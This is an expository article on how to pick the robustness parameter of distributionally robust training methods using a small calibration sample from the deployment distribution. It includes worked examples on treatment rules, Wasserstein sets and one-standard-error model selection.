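# Choosing how robust a model should be with a small calibration set from the deployment distribution

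## The problem: training data cannot say how robust a model should be

The *source distribution* is the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data, and the *deployment distribution* is the distribution of the cases the model is used on. The two often differ. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) gives two examples: officials design a welfare programme in one set of counties and run it in others, and doctors apply a treatment rule developed on one patient population to another. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) adds the example of a cheap air-quality sensor that engineers adjust against a reference instrument over the summer and then leave running through the winter.

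Robust training methods prepare a model for such differences. Before training, the analyst must choose a value for the *robustness parameter*, which sets how large a shift the model guards against. An analyst who can get a small sample from the deployment distribution (a *calibration set*) can train several models with different values and use the sample to pick one.

### Shifts, ordinary training and robust training

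The simplest kind of difference is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those in a drug trial, but respond to the drug in the same way as trial patients of the same age with the same test results. The relation between input and outcome can also change. When an engine develops a fault absent from the training records, the same sensor readings may correspond to a different remaining life.

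Under covariate shift, inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in training and deployment, but the inputs occur in different proportions. An analyst who knew the *density ratio*, meaning how much more likely each input is in deployment than in training, could reweight the training data and optimise the correct objective directly. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) considers the case where this ratio is unknown.

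The default way to train is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) instead looks for the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over an *uncertainty set*. The analyst specifies this set, which contains distributions within some distance of the source distribution. The robustness parameter controls how large the set is. At the parameter's lowest value, the set contains only the source distribution, and DRO reduces to ERM.

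More robustness is not always better. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the excess loss of a DRO model in deployment. Two terms of the bound depend on the size of the set of distributions the model is trained to handle. One is proportional to the gap between the deployment distribution and the nearest member of the set, so it shrinks as the set grows and reaches zero once the set includes the deployment distribution. The other comes from preparing for the worst case in the set, and it never decreases as the set grows. The set size that balances the two terms depends on how far the deployment distribution is from the source, and a sample from the source contains no information about that distance.

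A toy problem from Li and colleagues, extended slightly here, shows this without any sampling noise. The decision is a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z always equals 1 in the source data. ERM picks x = 1, which has a loss of 0 on that data. DRO also picks x = 1 as long as its set allows z to move by less than 1 on average. If the set allows more movement than that, DRO picks x = 0, which has a loss of 1 whatever z is. If z equals 3 in deployment, x = 1 has a loss of 2, so x = 0 is the better choice. If z equals 1.5, x = 1 has a loss of only 0.5 and is the better choice. The source data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which choice will be better.

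### Why held-out source data favours little robustness

Analysts still usually use the source data to choose the robustness parameter. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes how they try a grid of candidate values and keep the one with the best cross-validated performance. Cross-validation sets aside part of the training data, trains on the rest and scores the model on the part set aside. Choosing the parameter this way, without deployment data, is *source-only selection*.

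A source-only score measures performance without any shift, which is what ERM already aims to optimize. A robust model gives up some of that performance to do better on other distributions, but the score includes only the loss. No robust setting could beat ERM on this score with unlimited training data. One sometimes does when data are limited, because robust training also reduces overfitting, but a setting chosen for that reason may have little to do with the coming shift.

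Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found both outcomes when they scored robust models on resampled training data. For a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, a little robustness scored best, by 1.1%. For a portfolio of ten assets, zero robustness scored best, although the investor had only 50 months of returns and so knew little about the true distribution. Gotoh and colleagues call that choice "insufficiently robust" because a higher setting would have cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% while lowering its mean by 0.07%. The example shows that an average score on source-like data can overlook a large reduction in variance. It doesn't measure any loss in deployment, because the paper addresses error from scarce data rather than a move to a new population.

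Lawal and colleagues tuned 12 methods for putting error intervals around predictions, using only source data, and measured how they performed after a shift. Across seven engineering datasets, gains on the source validation data predicted gains on new data when there was no shift, and also under a soft shift, where deployment leaned towards one end of the range that the training data covered. Under a hard shift, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, the rank correlation between the two gains was only 0.04. This shows that source-based tuning can lose nearly all its value after a shift, but the number does not apply directly to the robustness parameter, because these were interval methods rather than DRO models and most of the hard shifts went outside the source range.

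The other common approach is to guess. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), many robust methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices because the extent of the shift is generally unknown. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that choosing too large an uncertainty set can degrade average performance when the deployment shift is mild. Both papers propose splitting the source data so that the held-out part differs from the rest. The score on the held-out part then reflects a shift within the source data, which may not resemble the shift at deployment.

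### A straight rule for a curved boundary

Mo and colleagues built a small example in which one can see the damage. It concerns *treatment rules*, functions that assign a treatment to each person from their characteristics. The *value* of a rule is the expected outcome when people follow it, and higher is better. Each person has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, and there are two treatments, A and B. The expected benefit of A over B is

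C(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − (x₁³ − 2x₁).

The ideal rule gives A to everyone above the curve x₂ = x₁³ − 2x₁ and B to everyone below it. The example allows only linear rules, which split the plane with a straight line.

In the source population, the two characteristics are independent and standard normal, so their mean is (0, 0). In deployment the mean moves to (1.47, 1.96) and nothing else changes. (The paper's text once gives the second coordinate as 1.69, but its figure and tables support 1.96.) Mo and colleagues compared an ordinary linear rule, which maximises value at the source, with a robust linear rule, which maximises the worst-case value over a large uncertainty set. They used 10,000 cases for fitting and another 100,000 for evaluation, so sampling error has almost no effect on the results.

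Values under different distributions are not comparable, so the comparison uses *relative regret*. A rule's relative regret under a distribution is the value of the best linear rule minus the value of the rule itself, divided by the absolute value of the best linear rule's value. It is zero when no linear rule does better. In the table, a rule's value is the expected difference between following it and doing the opposite, so a coin flip has a value of zero and a relative regret of 100%.

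| Rule | Value at the source | Relative regret at the source | Value in deployment | Relative regret in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear rule | 0.9982 | 0% | 0.2927 | 94.49% |
| Robust linear rule | 0.6253 | 37.36% | 4.8230 | 9.16% |
| Best linear rule for that distribution | 0.9982 | 0% | 5.3096 | 0% |

An analyst with held-out source data would see only the source columns and would choose the ordinary rule, which does much better there but is barely better than chance in deployment.

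The reason lies in where the two rules disagree. For a person at (2.5, 2), the formula gives C ≈ −8.6, so treatment A would be much worse for this person than B. The same formula implies that the best line for the source distribution runs through the origin with a slope of a little under one half, which puts this person on the A side. This mistake hardly matters at the source, because the point lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, where there is hardly anyone. But it lies about one standard deviation from the deployment centre. Mo and colleagues likewise explain that the region where the robust rule is right and the ordinary rule is wrong holds far more of the deployment population, and that the stakes per person there are generally higher.

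The robust rule is not a safe default either. Mo and colleagues kept it fixed and moved the deployment centre up to about 2.5 standard deviations from the source centre. The robust rule's relative regret ranged from 85.3 percentage points below the ordinary rule's to 37.4 points above it. When they instead chose the robustness parameter for each deployment centre using a calibration set of 50 cases, the range became 82.4 points below to 1.7 points above. The small sample therefore removed nearly all of the harm with little loss of the gain.

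### Why the restriction to straight lines matters

Covariate shift can move the best rule in this example only because the rule must be a straight line. With no such restriction, the best rule gives each person whichever treatment has the better expected outcome for someone with those characteristics; it follows the sign of C. That is a separate decision at every point of the plane, and changing how many people stand at each point changes none of the decisions. In symbols, if d(X) is +1 for treatment A and −1 for B, then for any non-negative weights w

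E[w(X) C(X) d(X)] ≤ E[w(X) |C(X)|],

and the rule d = sign(C) attains the maximum whatever the weights are. A straight line cannot be right everywhere. It has to accept errors in one place to avoid them in another, and the number of people in each place determines which errors are worth accepting.

The same problem arises in prediction. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study a model class that does not contain the true function but has one member within ε of it at every input. That member's squared error is at most ε² in any deployment. They prove that ERM, even with infinite data, can select a different member whose deployment error is close to ε² times the largest density ratio. With ε = 0.1 and a ratio of 25, the error is about 0.25 instead of at most 0.01. Their construction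 uses two predictors with equal source error. One has small errors spread evenly, while the other has errors concentrated in a region that is rare at the source and common in deployment. Because their source errors are equal, no amount of held-out source data can reveal which predictor will do better in deployment.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the model class does contain the truth, ordinary maximum-likelihood training is minimax optimal under covariate shift, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee.

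This suggests using a more flexible model instead of a robust one, which is sometimes right. But decision makers may want a simple rule, as Mo and colleagues point out, and a flexible model still has to learn the relation in regions where source data are thin. In Amortila and colleagues' bound for ERM, the error from limited sampling also grows in proportion to the density ratio. Flexibility also doesn't help if the relation itself changes. If the sign of C differs between source and deployment, the best rule differs too, even when the choice of rule is unrestricted.

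### The procedure, and the word "calibration"

Mo and colleagues propose a remedy in the same paper, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They train a *candidate model* on the source data for each value in a grid of robustness parameter values. They then score every candidate on a small sample from the deployment distribution and keep the one with the best score.

The sample thus determines the balance between doing well on the training distribution and doing well after a covariate shift. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (Li, Li and Luedtke, 2020) describes this trade-off. The sample only helps to choose among models trained on the source data. If the deployment distribution is very far from the source, all of these models may be poor, and Mo and colleagues recommend the method for distributions that are relatively close.

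"Calibration" in this procedure means setting the robustness parameter. Gotoh and colleagues use the word the same way, though they work from resampled training data. In most of machine learning, it means the accuracy of stated probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Lawal and colleagues apply the same idea to intervals: if a method's 95% intervals are well calibrated, about 95 in every 100 of them include the true value. The selected candidate can still give badly calibrated probabilities. In conformal prediction, a technique that puts intervals around any model's predictions, a "calibration set" is data that the analyst holds back from training to set the width of the intervals. Those data ordinarily come from the source distribution.

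## Training candidate models at several robustness levels

To train a range of candidate models, an analyst needs a parameter to increase in steps from ordinary training to strong robustness. Mo and colleagues use a limit on how much the deployment distribution may reweight the source population.

### A limit on the density ratio

Write w(x) for the density ratio of people with characteristics x. Every covariate shift that stays within the range of the source data corresponds to one such function, and its average over the source population is always 1. Mo and colleagues' uncertainty set contains every distribution for which

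(E[w(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ c,

where E is an average over the source distribution and k is a fixed number greater than 1. The left-hand side is the L^k norm of the density ratio, and c is the robustness parameter. A non-negative function that averages 1 has a norm of at least 1, and the norm equals 1 only if the function is 1 everywhere. At c = 1 the set therefore contains only the source distribution, which gives ordinary training. Raising c enlarges the set.

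With k = 2, the condition limits the variance of the density ratio to c² − 1, which is 3 when c = 2. A few kinds of people can then become much more common, as long as most do not. Raising k with c fixed puts more weight on the largest ratios, so the set shrinks. At infinite k, the condition is that w(x) ≤ c everywhere, so no kind of person can become more than c times as common.

Reweighting cannot add people whom the source population lacks. If the source has no one over 80 and the deployment population does, the deployment distribution lies outside the set at every value of c. The set does cover some changes besides covariate shift. Mo and colleagues point out that the size of a treatment's benefit may also change, as long as its sign stays the same for each person. Doubling the benefit for a group affects a rule's value in the same way as doubling the number of people in it, so w can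 account for both changes, within the same limit.

Other work often states the size of such a set as a divergence radius ρ. Mo and colleagues show that, for finite k, specifying ρ is equivalent to specifying c, with c = (k(k − 1)ρ + 1)^(1/k). For k = 2 this is c = √(1 + 2ρ), so ρ = 1.5 corresponds to c = 2.

### Turning the set into a training objective

Training requires the worst average loss over all the distributions in the set, and there are infinitely many of them. Duality, a standard technique in optimization, replaces that search with a search for one number, η. If Z is the loss and q = k/(k − 1), then

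worst average of Z over the set = minimum over η of { η + c · (E[(Z − η)₊^q])^(1/q) }.

Here (Z − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not, so only losses above η affect the average on the right. That average is over the source distribution alone, so an analyst can estimate it from the training data.

The case of infinite k is the easiest to work by hand. Then q = 1, and the worst average is the mean of the worst 1/c share of the losses, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. Suppose that a model has the following losses on ten equally likely source cases:

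0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12.

The mean loss is 3.4. At c = 5, each case's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so the worst reweighting puts half the probability on the loss of 12 and half on the loss of 8, which gives an average of 10. The formula gives the same answer when the cut-off η is 5. Only two losses exceed the cut-off, by 3 and 7, so the mean excess over the ten cases is 1 and the total is 5 + 5 × 1 = 10. Moving η to 3 or 10 gives a higher total of 11.

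Now compare this uneven model with an even one that loses exactly 5 on every case.

| c (infinite k) | Cases that count | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 3.4 | 5 |
| 2 | worst five | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | worst two | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | worst one | 12 | 5 |

ERM selects the uneven model, and DRO selects the even one once c exceeds about 1.54. If these were the only two models available, training at c = 2, 5 and 10 would produce the even model each time. Raising c above 10 would change nothing, because at c = 10 all the probability is already on a single case.

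The effect of a given c depends on k. With k = 2 and c = 2, the worst average for the uneven model is 9.6 instead of 6. The worst reweighting puts 54% of the probability on the loss of 12, more than five times its original share. It stays within the limit by giving six of the other cases no weight.

For a treatment rule, the loss for each person is −C(x)d(x), which is negative when the rule picks the better treatment. C is unknown, so Mo and colleagues estimate it from the source data with a flexible method. In their simulations they used a causal forest, which averages many decision trees. They put the estimate into the dual formula and search for the rule and the cut-off together. The search is hard because assignments to A or B change abruptly as the rule moves, so they replace the assignment with a smooth approximation. For finite k, the algorithm alternates between improving the rule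 and improving the cut-off, holding the other fixed. Because the problem is not convex, the search can stop at a rule that is not the best for its c.

### How large a shift a value of c covers

For normally distributed inputs, one can translate c into a distance. Suppose that the source inputs are independent and standard normal, and that in deployment their mean moves to μ while nothing else changes. The density ratio is then exp(μ·x − |μ|²/2), and its L^k norm is exp((k − 1)|μ|²/2). The set contains the shifted distribution exactly when

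|μ|² ≤ 2 log c / (k − 1).

With k = 2 and c = 20, the right-hand side is 5.99, so the set contains every shift in the mean of up to 2.45 standard deviations. (Mo and colleagues give the limit for this case as 4 log 5, or 6.44, which does not match their formula.) With two inputs, a circle of that radius around the source mean encloses 95% of the source population. The deployment centre in the example with the curved boundary, (1.47, 1.96), lies almost exactly on that circle.

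The distance grows slowly with c. Raising c from 1 to 2 extends it from 0 to 1.18 standard deviations, while raising c from 10 to 20 extends it only from 2.15 to 2.45. It also depends heavily on k. At c = 20, the distance is 1.73 for k = 3 and 4.90 for k = 1.25. At infinite k, the set contains no shift of the mean, however small, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means has no upper limit.

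The length of μ combines the movements of all the inputs. With two inputs, a length of 2.45 lets each move by 1.73 standard deviations, but with ten inputs it lets each move by only 0.77. Many small differences between two populations can therefore add up to a shift that only a large c covers.

These distances help choose a grid of values for c, but they do not identify the best one. An uncertainty set that includes the deployment distribution also contains every other reweighting within the limit, and training optimizes for the worst of them, which may be very different from the shift that occurs. A model trained with a smaller uncertainty set that excludes the deployment distribution can therefore do better in deployment than one trained with a set that includes it.

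### Wasserstein radius and robust satisficing

Many DRO methods measure a shift by how far it moves cases rather than how much it reweights them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a radius r of the training data, and r = 0 gives ERM. When two normal distributions differ only in their means, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the means. A radius of 2.45 around the standard normal distribution therefore includes the same mean shifts as c = 20 with k = 2, although the two sets otherwise differ. The Wasserstein set can include distributions with people over 80 even when the source has none. But its radius is in the units of the data, so measuring an input in grams instead of kilograms changes which shifts count as small.

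*Robust satisficing* starts from a different number, the tolerance ε, which is how much average training loss the analyst is willing to give up. Let τ be the lowest achievable training loss plus ε. The method looks for the decision with the smallest slope κ such that, for every distribution P,

expected loss under P ≤ τ + κ × (Wasserstein distance from P to the training data).

The slope measures how quickly the guarantee weakens as the data move away from the training distribution. A larger tolerance allows a flatter slope, and a tolerance of zero allows only decisions that minimise the training loss.

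A toy problem from Li and colleagues, with loss |1 − xz| and z = 1 in the source data, shows that it can matter whether a grid varies the DRO radius or the robust satisficing tolerance. DRO switches from x = 1 to x = 0 at a radius of 1, so even a fine grid of radii produces only two models. Robust satisficing with tolerance ε picks x = 1 − ε, which moves smoothly from 1 to 0 as ε increases. If z is 1.5 in deployment, the better of the two DRO decisions has a loss of 0.5, while a tolerance of one third gives x = 2/3 and a loss of zero. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that the two methods produce the same family of solutions when the problem is convex. That holds here too, but DRO reaches the intermediate decisions only at a radius of exactly 1, where they all tie, so a grid of radii would almost certainly miss them.

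### What a larger radius gains and costs

One can now write out Li and colleagues' August 2026 bound on a DRO model's loss in deployment. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the source and deployment distributions. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, whatever the decision. With high probability,

excess loss in deployment ≤ L·(D − r)₊ + Λ(r) + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

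Excess loss is the loss beyond that of the best decision for the deployment distribution. Increasing the radius r can reduce the first term and raise the second. The first, L·(D − r)₊, accounts for the part of the shift outside the set. The second, the penalty Λ(r), is the most that the expected loss of the best source decision can rise within the set. The other terms do not depend on r. J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses at the source and in deployment, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n training cases. The bound for ERM replaces the first two terms with L·D, and the bound for robust satisficing replaces them with κ·D + ε, where κ is never greater than L.

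Whether the DRO bound improves on the ERM bound depends on how fast the penalty grows. By the definition of L, the penalty cannot exceed L·r. If it grows at that full rate, then for any radius up to D

L·(D − r) + L·r = L·D,

which is the ERM bound again, and any radius beyond D makes the bound worse. Robustness then gains nothing in the bound at any radius. Suppose instead that the penalty grows at half the full rate, with L = 1 and D = 2. The two terms sum to 2 at r = 0, to 1.5 at r = 1, to 1 at r = 2 and to 1.5 at r = 3. The gain comes entirely from the difference between how sensitive the best source decision is and how sensitive a decision could possibly be.

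In the toy problem, the penalty grows at the full rate, so the bound shows no benefit from DRO, even though a radius above 1 helps when z equals 3 in deployment. The model can improve without the upper bound improving, and this bound is too loose to rank particular candidates.

In some problems, the radius has no effect. In the newsvendor problem, a shop chooses how much stock to order and pays for each unit left over and each unit short. Once demand exceeds the order, each further unit of demand costs the shop the same amount, however much it ordered. When shortages cost more than leftovers, the worst case in a Wasserstein set therefore adds the same amount to the expected cost of every order, so their ranking doesn't change. Li and colleagues note that Wasserstein DRO reduces to ERM for this loss if the set places no further restriction on the shift. Candidates trained at different radii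 would then all be the same model, and using a calibration set to choose among them would waste it.

In their newsvendor simulation, Li and colleagues restricted the set to normal distributions with a fixed covariance. The shop had limited total capacity and sold two products, with shortage costs of 3 per unit for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Robust training tended to move stock towards product 2. When demand in deployment grew mainly for product 2, DRO could beat ERM. When it grew mainly for product 1, DRO stayed close to ERM at a small radius and became worse as the radius rose to four times the true shift. The shift was the same size in both cases, so size alone did not determine how much robustness was useful. Scores on a calibration set reflect both the size and the direction of the shift.

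Too large a radius also raised costs in their simulation of ten shops that order stock before demand rises. With an initial price of 5 per unit and an emergency price of 30, DRO models designed for a much larger increase than the true one ordered so much stock that they cost substantially more than ERM. The disadvantage shrank as the initial price rose to 20, because the models over-ordered less when stock was more expensive.

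### Building the grid

The grid should include the ERM model, because otherwise the procedure has to choose some robustness even when there is no shift. Mo and colleagues expect calibration to select c = 1 in that case, though the grid they list for their main simulation starts at 1.19. They trained the ordinary rule separately, so adding it to the candidates requires no further training.

Neighbouring candidates should differ enough to be worth comparing. Mo and colleagues train 100 robust rules, with c running from 1.19 to 20 in steps of 0.19. These equal steps in c add very unequal amounts to the shift covered. For standard normal inputs and k = 2, the smallest value, 1.19, covers mean shifts of up to 0.59 standard deviations, while the upper half of the grid, about 50 rules, adds less than 0.3. To space the candidates evenly by mean shift s, an analyst can set c = exp((k − 1)s²/2). For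 shifts of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 standard deviations and k = 2, this gives c = 1, 1.13, 1.65, 3.08, 7.39 and 22.8. These six models span slightly more than Mo and colleagues' range.

The rules that Mo and colleagues fitted to data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments, are also close together at the top of the range. Each rule has an intercept and 12 coefficients for patient characteristics. The table gives the distance between the full sets of coefficients at successive values of c, calculated from their published figures. It also gives the extra mean shift that each step would cover if the inputs were standard normal. For scale, the vector of 12 coefficients has a length between 0.9 and 1 at every setting.

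| Step in c | Extra mean shift covered (standard deviations) | Change in the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4.8 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| 4.8 to 8.6 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8.6 to 12.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 12.4 to 16.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 16.2 to 20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Coefficients can change without altering many decisions, so a more direct check is to count the cases on which models at neighbouring robustness levels disagree. This count doesn't require outcome data. If two models make the same decision for each person in the calibration set, they will get the same score, and the analyst can drop one of them. Dropping near-duplicates also avoids some unnecessary comparisons on the small sample.

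Gotoh and colleagues give another reason to put more candidates at the low end. Their parameter δ is zero for ordinary training and grows with robustness. They prove that when δ is small and data are plentiful, the variance of the reward falls roughly in proportion to δ, while its mean changes roughly in proportion to δ². A little robustness therefore reduces the variance substantially and the mean only slightly. In all their experiments, the benefit diminished as δ grew. In the portfolio problem, they considered values between 2 and 5 reasonable. Researchers commonly make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, which gave δ = 30, 31 and 33. A grid built from those three confidence levels would contain three almost identical models, all of them very conservative. After a large shift, however, the best candidate may have a much higher δ,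 so the grid needs some high values too.

The amount of training data limits how large c can usefully be. With k = 2, the worst reweighting of n cases can carry only as much information as n/c² equally weighted cases. For 1,000 cases and c = 20 that is 2.5 cases, and from c = 31.6 upwards the worst reweighting can put all the weight on a single case. Mo and colleagues trained up to c = 20 on 1,000 cases, but their rules were linear with limited coefficients, which left little room to fit individual people. A flexible model could end up fitting a handful of outliers. In their theoretical guarantee, one of the constants that multiply the error grows roughly as c⁷ for large c when k = 2, and in proportion to c when k is infinite. These are worst-case rates, but they also suggest limiting c. If the highest setting on the grid does best on the calibration set, it makes sense to train a few models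 beyond it, as long as there is enough training data to support them.

Secondary parameters are best fixed in advance, so that the small sample is used only to choose c. Mo and colleagues set k = 2 throughout their main simulation. A smaller k gives a larger set, which offers more protection but a looser guarantee. They also tried 1.25, 1.5, 3 and infinity, and found that the calibrated rules' performance was not very sensitive to the choice. This is plausible, since k and c both control the size of the set, and changing c can partly make up for a different k. They chose the limit on the size of the coefficients from five values by ten-fold cross-validation of the ordinary rule, and used the same limit for every robust rule. That saves time and keeps the candidates comparable, although a limit that suits the ordinary rule may be too loose for a rule trained at c = 20.

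### Training cost and other parameters

The compute needed for training is roughly the number of candidates times the compute for one model, which is small for a hundred linear rules but large for a hundred large neural networks. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robust optimizer for neural networks that adds insignificant overhead per run compared with AdamW, a standard optimizer, so the extra compute comes mainly from the number of runs. The paper's image and tabular experiments used 100 to 200 trials per method, but each trial varied the learning rate and other settings along with the robustness parameter. An analyst who chooses those other settings first can use far fewer trials.

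The analyst needs to train the candidates only once, because they depend only on source data. A hospital group could train one set of candidates and let each hospital choose among them with its own calibration set. Mo and colleagues' simulations worked this way.

In Feoktistov and colleagues' method, the robustness parameter does not directly set the size of an uncertainty set. The method divides the training data into groups, such as classes or data sources, and gives more weight to groups with higher losses. A penalty λ keeps the weights near a reference distribution. Smaller values of λ give more robustness, and ordinary training corresponds to an infinitely large λ. For example, if two groups of equal size have average losses of 0.2 and 0.5 and equal reference weights, the worst-case weight on the second group is 57% at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 0.1 and nearly 100% at λ = 0.001. Feoktistov and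 colleagues searched between 0.001 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. That range does not include ordinary training, so an analyst who uses it should add an ERM model.

Training a neural network twice with the same settings but different random seeds produces two different models. If the seed changes the model more than a small step in λ does, neighbouring candidates will differ mostly by chance. Taking wider steps and using the same seed for every candidate reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

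An analyst can tune other parameters in the same way if changing them moves the model between ordinary training and greater caution. Examples include fixed group weights and a pessimism penalty, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the training data.

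## Choosing among the candidates, step by step

After training the candidates, an analyst can compare them on the calibration set. The comparison is simplest when every example has a label that shows whether each candidate's output is right. Treatment rules are harder to score because each person's record shows the outcome of only one treatment.

### The algorithm

The steps below follow Mo and colleagues' procedure and add details that matter when the calibration set is small.

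1. Choose the metric and the selection rule before seeing any scores.
2. Draw the calibration set from deployment cases in the way that the model will meet them in use, and label every case.
3. Keep these examples out of training, and out of the choice of secondary parameters such as the limit on the size of the coefficients.
4. Run every candidate on the same examples. Save the result for each example as well as the total.
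5. Find the candidate with the best score. Compare every other candidate with it example by example, and calculate the average difference and its standard error.
6. Apply the selection rule.
7. Record the scores of all the candidates, along with the choice.

The metric should reflect how much harm errors do in use. Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, a guide for ecologists, point out that counting errors gives the same score to predicted probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 when the event occurs. That is fine if the model only triggers a yes-or-no action. If people will use the probabilities, log loss is a better choice, because its penalty grows as the probability the model gave to the actual outcome falls.

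### A worked example with 60 examples

Suppose an analyst has trained five classifiers and has 60 calibration examples (all the numbers here are invented). The model trained with a robustness parameter of 5 makes the fewest errors, so the table compares each of the others with it. In the third column, the first number in brackets is how many examples only the model with parameter 5 gets right, and the second is how many only the other model gets right.

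| Robustness parameter | Errors | Examples on which one model is right and the other wrong | Gap in error rate (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 21 | 13 (11 to 2) | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 9 (7 to 2) | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 7 (4 to 3) | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 16 | 8 (6 to 2) | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Only the disagreements affect the gap. If the best model alone is right on a examples out of n, and the other model alone is right on b, then

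gap = (a − b)/n, with standard error √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

For the models at 5 and 2.5, a = 4 and b = 3. The gap is 1/60, or 1.7 points, and the standard error is √(7 − 1/60)/60, or 4.4 points. The sample therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either model. The gap between the model at 5 and ERM is more than two and a half standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that some robustness helps.

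Standard errors are rough with so few disagreements, so exact probabilities are a useful check. If two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses split 11 to 2 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, and nine tosses split 7 to 2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. The case against ERM is therefore much stronger than the case against 1.5.

The comparison has to be paired because the models share most of their errors. The models at 5 and 2.5 both get the same nine examples wrong. Treating their error rates as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 7.4 points instead of 4.4. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019) proves a related result for large samples. Under certain assumptions, cross-validation can reliably pick the better of two prediction methods even when its separate estimates of their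 errors are almost the same.

A different metric can change the ranking. Suppose the task is to detect a disease, and a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the model at 5 made six misses and six false alarms, and the model at 2.5 made three misses and ten false alarms, their weighted error totals would be 36 and 25. The model at 2.5 would then be better, despite making one more error.

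### The best score, or the least robust model close to it

Mo and colleagues take the candidate with the best score, which in the example is the model at 5. The main alternative is the *one-standard-error rule*, which statisticians have used since the 1980s. The rule is to choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. ERM is the usual default here, so the natural version of the rule is to take the least robust candidate within that range. This is the model at 2.5, since the gaps between the best score and the scores for 1.5 and ERM are larger than their standard errors.

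The original rule uses the standard error of the best score, which is 5.2 points in the example. Yates and colleagues explain that this overstates the uncertainty in a comparison, because all the models will do badly on the same unusual cases, so the rule can choose too simple a model. *Parsimonious model selection using information theory* (Yates, Richards and Brook, 2021) introduced a modified rule that multiplies the standard error of the best score by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' losses. For the model at 2.5, this gives a threshold of 3.1 points. The original rule, the modified rule and the standard errors in the table all lead to 2.5 here, but they can differ in practice. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) used such rules to decide how many resonances (peaks in how strongly a nucleus reacts) to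 fit to nuclear data. The original rule selected far too few, while the modified rule came close to the true number.

In tests on ordinary prediction problems, choosing the model with the best score has mostly worked better than the one-standard-error rule. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) compared the two for the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak variables. On two real datasets, the model with the best score predicted better in 52% to 59% of random splits. The one-standard-error rule was usually better at identifying which variables belonged in the model, but this advantage is irrelevant here because a robustness parameter has no true value to recover. In *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025), the rule raised the test error of decision trees by 9.7% compared with taking the best score, and the simpler trees it chose were also less stable.

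The rule can also go to the end of the grid when scores are noisy. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) fitted linear models across several sites without pooling their data. In three of its harder settings, the rule chose a model with no variables in 46%, 76% and 98% of runs. With a small calibration set, the rule can likewise return to ERM however large the shift is. If there were 15 examples instead of 60, with the same rates of error and disagreement, the standard errors would double and the rule would choose 1.5. With eight examples it would choose ERM, which ignores the expected shift that led the analyst to collect the sample.

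However, the best score is partly luck, so it can favour more robustness than is needed. Mo and colleagues note that even when the deployment distribution matches the source, a finite sample can lead to a choice of c above 1 and reduce the rule's value. Keeping a default unless another candidate is clearly better protects against this. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) applies such a rule to a similar choice, between two kinds of forest that estimate treatment effects. "Adaptive" forests use the same data to shape the trees and to estimate the effects, while "honest" forests use separate data for each. The paper's rule keeps the honest forest unless the adaptive one does better by at least t standard errors on the same held-out cases.

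Its benchmark shows that the best threshold depends on which model tends to be right. The adaptive forest was better on most datasets, so raising t from 0 to 1.6 steadily increased the average loss from wrong choices. The rule still did better than always using either kind of forest until t reached about 1.2. At t = 1, the rule did slightly worse than the adaptive forest where the treatment effects were easiest to detect, and better where the data were noisy. The paper uses t = 1 but doesn't claim it is optimal, because the best value depends on how likely each mistake is and how much loss it causes.

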